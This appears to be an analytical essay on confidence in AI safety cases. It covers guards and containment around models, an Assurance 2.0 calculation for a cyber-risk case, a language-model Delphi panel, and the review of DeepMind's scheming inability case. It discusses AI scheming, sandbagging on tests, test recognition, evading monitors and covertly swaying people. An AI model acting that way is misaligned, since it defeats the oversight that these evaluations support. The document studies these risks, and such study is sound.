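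Low prior confidence hinders a modest claim less than this suggests. By the formula for failure-free tests, an assessor who starts with 1% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would need about 10,200 successes to reach 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³. Running that many sessions with a language model is feasible.

Doubts about the tests limit how much confidence passing them can provide. If the same assessor also sees a 1% chance that the model is worse than 10⁻³ and the tests would miss this, confidence can never exceed 50%, however many tests the model passes. An assessor with 90% initial confidence and the same doubt could reach nearly 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection is therefore strongest where testers cannot rule out a shared blind spot or a model that recognises tests.

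### A simpler guard around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that limit the harm it can do. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that developers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while they run.

Engineers have long used this idea in control systems. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in mission-critical engineering, traces it to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a decision module hands control to a verified fallback when the system nears the edge of its safe range. Zhao and colleagues suggested a version in which a simpler classifier takes over when the main one's confidence is low. But *GURU* notes that a model's uncertainty estimates become less reliable when inputs differ from the training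 data, which is when a check matters most. The guard should therefore determine when to intervene without relying on the model's confidence.

At the hospital, the model could list the medicines in a fixed format. A short conventional program would then compare each dose with the prescribing record and send any letter that does not match to a pharmacist. This program is simple enough that it might have no faults, so Littlewood and Rushby's argument for two channels applies. If the model gets a dose wrong in 1% of letters, and there is a 1% chance that the program has a fault, the chance that any given letter goes out with a dose that differs from the record is at most 10⁻⁴.

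The guard also removes most of the problems with testing. A perfect guard blocks a wrong dose whether it comes from an ordinary letter, a malicious instruction or a new version of the model. If an attacker can make the model fail every time, the 10⁻⁴ bound no longer holds, but the chance that any wrong dose gets through is still at most 1%, which is the probability that the guard is imperfect. Confidence in the system then depends on a short program that engineers can inspect and prove correct.

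*Containment Verification* (2026) shows what must still be trusted after such a proof. It uses Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, to verify that a boundary around an AI model holds whatever action the model chooses. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, its training or its prompts, but it depends on a correct boundary policy, on Dafny's verifier and compiler, and on a small piece of connecting code. It also assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface it describes, so it does not cover data that an agent sends by another route. An assessor who claims a probability of perfection for the guard needs evidence on each of these points.

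A guard can prevent only the failures that its designers can specify. The hospital's program would not detect bad advice about when to seek help, or a dose that was already wrong in the prescribing record. For many uses of language models, nobody can write a simple rule that separates good output from bad. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the checker in these cases will often have to be another AI system. Similarly, a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to detect other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for such checkers to be different in kind from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. But an AI checker is too complex for a credible claim of perfection, and it may fail on the same difficult inputs as the model. Its failure rate has to be estimated from tests, which are subject to the same doubts about demands, graders and updates as tests of the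 model.

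## Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases

HIP-LLM estimates how often a model gets ordinary tasks wrong. Developers of frontier models also have to argue that a model will not help cause a disaster that has never happened, and nobody has a failure rate for that. Many of their safety cases argue instead from what the model can do. An inability argument claims that the model is not capable enough to cause a particular harm. If it is capable enough, the developer needs a control argument, which relies on safeguards, or a trustworthiness argument, which relies on the model not to misuse the ability.

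In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to calculate confidence in part of an inability argument about cyber attacks. A year later, outside reviewers applied the same method to a published safety case from Google DeepMind and decided not to put a number on their confidence.

### Seven probabilities for a seven-day response

Barrett and colleagues started from a published template whose top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim is that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks. Developers can test this by giving the model hacking tasks. The other subclaim is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. Developers can't write tests for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release.

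They filled in this second branch with hypothetical details. The developer would detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days, and an AI-assisted attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. The argument for the damage limit is that no earlier novel attack cost more than that in the week after its detection. This assumes that AI-assisted attacks will be no worse than past ones, and it leaves out any damage before detection.

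The seven-day response depends on three steps. For each one, Barrett and colleagues assigned a confidence based on the evidence and another for the side-claim that makes the evidence relevant:

| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
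| The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh probability, 0.8, is for the side-claim that the steps follow each other without delay. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2 in one place. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives only a trivial lower bound of zero.

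Since the inputs are invented, neither result describes a real developer. The reverse calculation is more informative. For 95% confidence in the seven-day response, with all seven parts equally certain, each part needs about 99.3% under either rule:

- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.9929

Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard for any of these parts, and the fragment is only a small piece of a full case. One part depends on executives switching off a profitable product within a day. By the rule used earlier for perfect products, 99.3% confidence in that part would require about 140 similar emergencies in which the developer had done so every time.

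In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example while revising their rules for combining confidence. They consider the product exact here because each step begins only after the previous one has succeeded, so the three figures are already conditional probabilities. Their result is 21.8%, before adjusting for the side-claim about delays.

The product, 21.8%, is the exact chance that the developer meets all three deadlines. It is a minimum for the chance that the main claim holds, because that claim requires only that the whole response take no more than seven days. For example, if monitoring takes two days and the revision takes three, the developer misses the first deadline but can still finish in time. A better calculation would estimate how long each step takes and find the chance that the total exceeds seven days, which would make the probability part of the argument itself.

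### Asking a panel of language models

Somebody has to supply the probabilities that go into such a calculation. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Each instance played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The procedure was:

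1. Each instance reads a description of the question and gives a probability.
2. If the standard deviation of the answers is below 10 percentage points, the panel stops.
3. Otherwise, every instance sees a summary of the answers and tries again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final estimate is a weighted average that gives more weight to instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

The panel's validation test used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions dated from after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the experiment. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters, meaning they were closer to how often the events happened.

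Good calibration does not show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between any of them. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than Metaculus. Barrett and colleagues point out that the comparison is also uneven because the human forecasters sometimes had over six months of more recent news. They suggest repeating it with human forecasts from the model's knowledge cutoff date.

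They then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight doubts about the cyber case would prove justified:

| Doubt | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
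| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers have limited knowledge of how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

If the doubts were independent, the chance that none was justified would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve most of them before finishing a real safety case.

The estimates varied by only four to seven percentage points over ten runs, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human judgement. But repeatable answers can be consistently wrong. All 50 experts were copies of one model, so a misconception in its training would affect every role. Instances that keep their first answer also get more weight, whether or not that answer was good.

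Seven of the eight estimates are within 11 points of each other, so the panel barely ranks the doubts, except for scheming. This may be partly because the questions are too vague. Unlike a Metaculus question, which specifies an event and a date, "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" describes nothing specific that would settle it. A newer model might forecast much better, but nobody could check its accuracy on questions like these. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining language models with human experts, who could add recent information and knowledge of the field.

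### Which doubt to investigate first

Even rough probabilities might help a safety team decide where to start. Barrett and colleagues propose dealing first with doubts about the logic of the argument, and then with those that could force major changes to it or to the system. The team ranks the rest by a score:

priority = (probability that the doubt is justified + confidence gained by refuting it) / effort

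The team can also give each term a weight. The example compares two doubts about the seven-day response, with every weight set to 1:

| | Novel attacks have stayed hidden for weeks | Managers under pressure ignore the shutdown protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is justified | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Confidence gained by refuting it | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Priority | 1.38 | 0.85 |

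The confidence gained hardly affects the result, because it is about a tenth the size of the probability. Leaving it out gives 1.25 and 0.81, in the same order. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues recommend trying different weights.

The numbers in the example also conflict. Confidence that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day starts at 60% and rises to 85% if the team refutes the doubt about hidden attacks. That doubt has a 75% chance of being justified. If the 60% already allows for the doubt, the law of total probability implies about 52% confidence in one-day detection even when the doubt is justified, which is hard to believe. If the 60% does not allow for it, the overall result of 17% is too high. The values are only illustrative, but a reviewer would have found the conflict much harder to spot in a purely verbal assessment.

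### The outside review of DeepMind's case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company, arguing that the model is incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of six reviewers who each worked on it about one day a week for three months, about four person-months in total. The review demonstrates Assurance 2.0 but is not an independent test of it, because Bloomfield helped invent the method.

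DeepMind first argues that a misaligned model under normal oversight would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness includes knowing and using facts about its own deployment. DeepMind then uses tests to show that the model lacks these abilities.

The reviewers counter the first part with two examples of great harm that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty code. Only the first meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which requires at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

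Neither incident involved scheming, but both count against the wording of DeepMind's top claim, that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind.

For the second part, the reviewers rated how strongly the tests confirm each claim, on a scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation":

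| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The ratings fall in the last row because a model could fail the tests and still be dangerous in use. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness check whether the model realises that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so a model might fail them because it is bad at using tools. The tests also mostly run in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up through memory. The best evidence from the stealth tests is that the model did badly at covering its tracks and evading a monitor. But in a test of sabotaging decisions, current models swayed people 35–56% of the time without detection.

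The model might also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to the reviewers, gave no argument for ruling it out. This doubt capped confidence in the earlier calculations, and running more of the same tests would not reduce it.

Confidence in an inability claim also goes out of date. DeepMind limited its case to the model's immediate successors over the following four months. The case relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness and planning abilities, and the reviewers note that developers are trying to improve both because they make a model more useful.

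### Why the reviewers gave no probability

The reviewers considered expressing their ratings as likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the test results would be if a claim were true with how probable they would be if it were false. They left the ratios out of the main text because the inputs were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the results apply to real use.

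Overlap between the tests can greatly change the assessor's confidence. If each failed test of situational awareness is twice as likely when the model lacks the ability, eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by 2¹¹, or 2,048, and raise confidence that the model lacks it from 50% to 99.95%. The reviewers count only about three distinct tests, and three independent failures would multiply the odds by 8 and raise confidence to 89%. Counting three tests instead of eleven would therefore leave the assessor with more than 200 times as much doubt.

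Two members of the team weighed the evidence this way. They found that the method forced them to examine it from different angles, but that "the outputs were not directly useful". They recommend the method to other reviewers who have time.

The team did not assess confidence in the top claim. In Assurance 2.0, a confidence figure means little until the argument is sound and its authors have dealt with the defeaters, and neither was true here. Important terms had no precise definition, some reasoning steps had no stated justification, and many doubts remained open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example case for a company called RobotCorp. The case includes DeepMind's argument as additional support and replaces "severe harm" with a numerical threshold, but it was also too immature for a confidence assessment.

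Refusing to calculate confidence is reasonable when an argument has obvious gaps, since a number could distract from them. But the method then provides no figure in the cases that should worry a decision-maker most. If a company releases a model anyway, as it may, its executives will have a list of problems but no estimate of how much they matter together.

DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the review's main text includes no response from DeepMind to the findings. DeepMind had already raised about half of the doubts the reviewers list, including sandbagging and the small number of human participants in its comparisons. It considered these doubts important but still expected its case to hold in the near future. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was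 acceptable.

They judge the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they cannot tell whether DeepMind used it for one or meant it as research. If it was research, some omissions, such as the lack of a full hazard analysis, are less serious. They also praise DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and consider the gaps typical of the field.

### How developers state their confidence

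Developers mostly express their confidence in words. The abstract of DeepMind's paper describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, while the diagram of the argument states that it "could not" cause severe harm. These are different levels of confidence, and neither is given as a number.

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models. The first, in 2025, described the risk of sabotage as very low but not completely negligible. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that report in October 2025 and another, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. METR worked more closely with the developer than DeepMind's reviewers did.

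OpenAI's standard in 2025 was also expressed in words. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company would not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group of senior staff recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversaw their decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting these rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

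None of these phrases gives a probability or a minimum level of confidence, whereas British nuclear guidance expects 95–99% confidence in a claimed failure probability. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines on how frontier developers should assess confidence and recommended writing some.

Other parts of the evidence do include numbers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported had cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. These figures measure how often scheming occurred, but they do not establish how confident anyone should be that the rate will be the same in real use, or that a model that schemes less than 1% of the time is safe enough.

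Developers also set capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards, and Feakins and colleagues compare these with the safety integrity levels (SILs) of older industries. The comparison is partial because each SIL specifies a range of failure probabilities, while a capability level describes what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues suggest developing industry standards for the hazards behind each level, which could supply the missing thresholds.

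### The case for numbers

Barrett and colleagues argue that stating confidence as a probability could help developers see which doubts matter most, compare arguments and decide when they have done enough. It could also help executives, who may not be able to judge the technical evidence themselves. They suggest a one-page diagram showing the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. They expect the calculated confidence to be low at present for a realistic cyber case, and think this would rightly prompt questions.

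They also advise giving the chance of harm rather than the chance of no harm. "A 10% chance of harm" tends to make people more cautious than "a 90% chance of no harm".

Setting priorities seems the strongest of these uses because it requires only a rough ranking. A stopping rule needs accurate figures, and the argument for one has weakened since 2025. Barrett and colleagues thought that a number could show when to stop work on a less critical system, and they placed the models of that time towards the less critical end of the scale. For the most critical systems, they expected developers to need the maximum effort anyway. By August 2026, eWeek was reporting that OpenAI's models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Developers of such models can no longer plausibly make an inability argument about cyber attacks, so they need evidence that their controls work.

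Numbers would also make developers more accountable. Suppose a developer publishes 95% confidence in each of 40 claims that later events can settle. About two of them should turn out false, and if ten do, the developer was overconfident. Nobody can show that a claim to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk was wrong by a particular amount. Checking numbers against outcomes works for claims about monitoring or response times, but not for the top claim about a catastrophe, because society cannot accept the failures needed to build a record.

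### The case for qualitative judgement

Feakins and colleagues report that the vast majority of safety analyses for frontier models are qualitative, and say that older industries also accept qualitative arguments. They expect many quantitative methods to struggle because frontier models are unpredictable and highly uncertain. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 specialists in conventional systems, 13 of whom had negative views of quantitative confidence methods. Only one was positive, after using Bayesian networks and finding that experts could give useful estimates for them.

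Better estimates may not solve the problem posed by novel hazards. In the cyber case, the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can predict novel attacks. If doubts remain about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, which means estimating how likely and how harmful those unpredictable attacks would be. Barrett and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other kinds of harm. They suggest more emphasis on resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm whatever its cause.

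There is also little agreement on the underlying science. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and lists open problems at every stage of risk management, including estimating severity and likelihood and deciding which risks to accept.

Extreme harms are also difficult to assess because engineers often measure risk by combining a harm's probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk, so the calculation cannot distinguish a 1% chance from one in a million. They suggest using the ALARP principle described earlier, under which a developer could stop reducing the risk only when the effort or expense of reducing it further would be grossly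 disproportionate to the benefit.

False precision is a danger even for ordinary harms. If all seven inputs in the cyber example were 0.1 higher, the product would be 41%, and if they were all 0.1 lower, it would be 7%. Two careful experts could easily disagree by that much. A reader who saw only "17%" would not know how wide the range was. A developer can avoid this by publishing the range and the inputs.

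Qualitative judgement also has weaknesses. Two teams might interpret the reviewers' "weak confirmation" differently, and the term gives decision-makers no guidance on how to weigh weak evidence against a very severe harm. Feakins and colleagues would reduce the dependence on such judgements about final tests by gathering evidence throughout a model's development, including decisions about its training data. They argue that engineering decisions throughout development, rather than a test at the end, make an aircraft engine safe to use.

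The two approaches suit different parts of the same case. A developer cannot measure how often unknown kinds of attack will escape detection, so a list of specific doubts is more informative than a probability for that part. Drills, however, can show whether staff follow the shutdown protocol. By the rule used earlier for perfect products, 20 unannounced drills without a failure would support about 95% confidence that the next one will succeed. That figure applies to a real emergency only if managers in the drills believe they are giving up real revenue.
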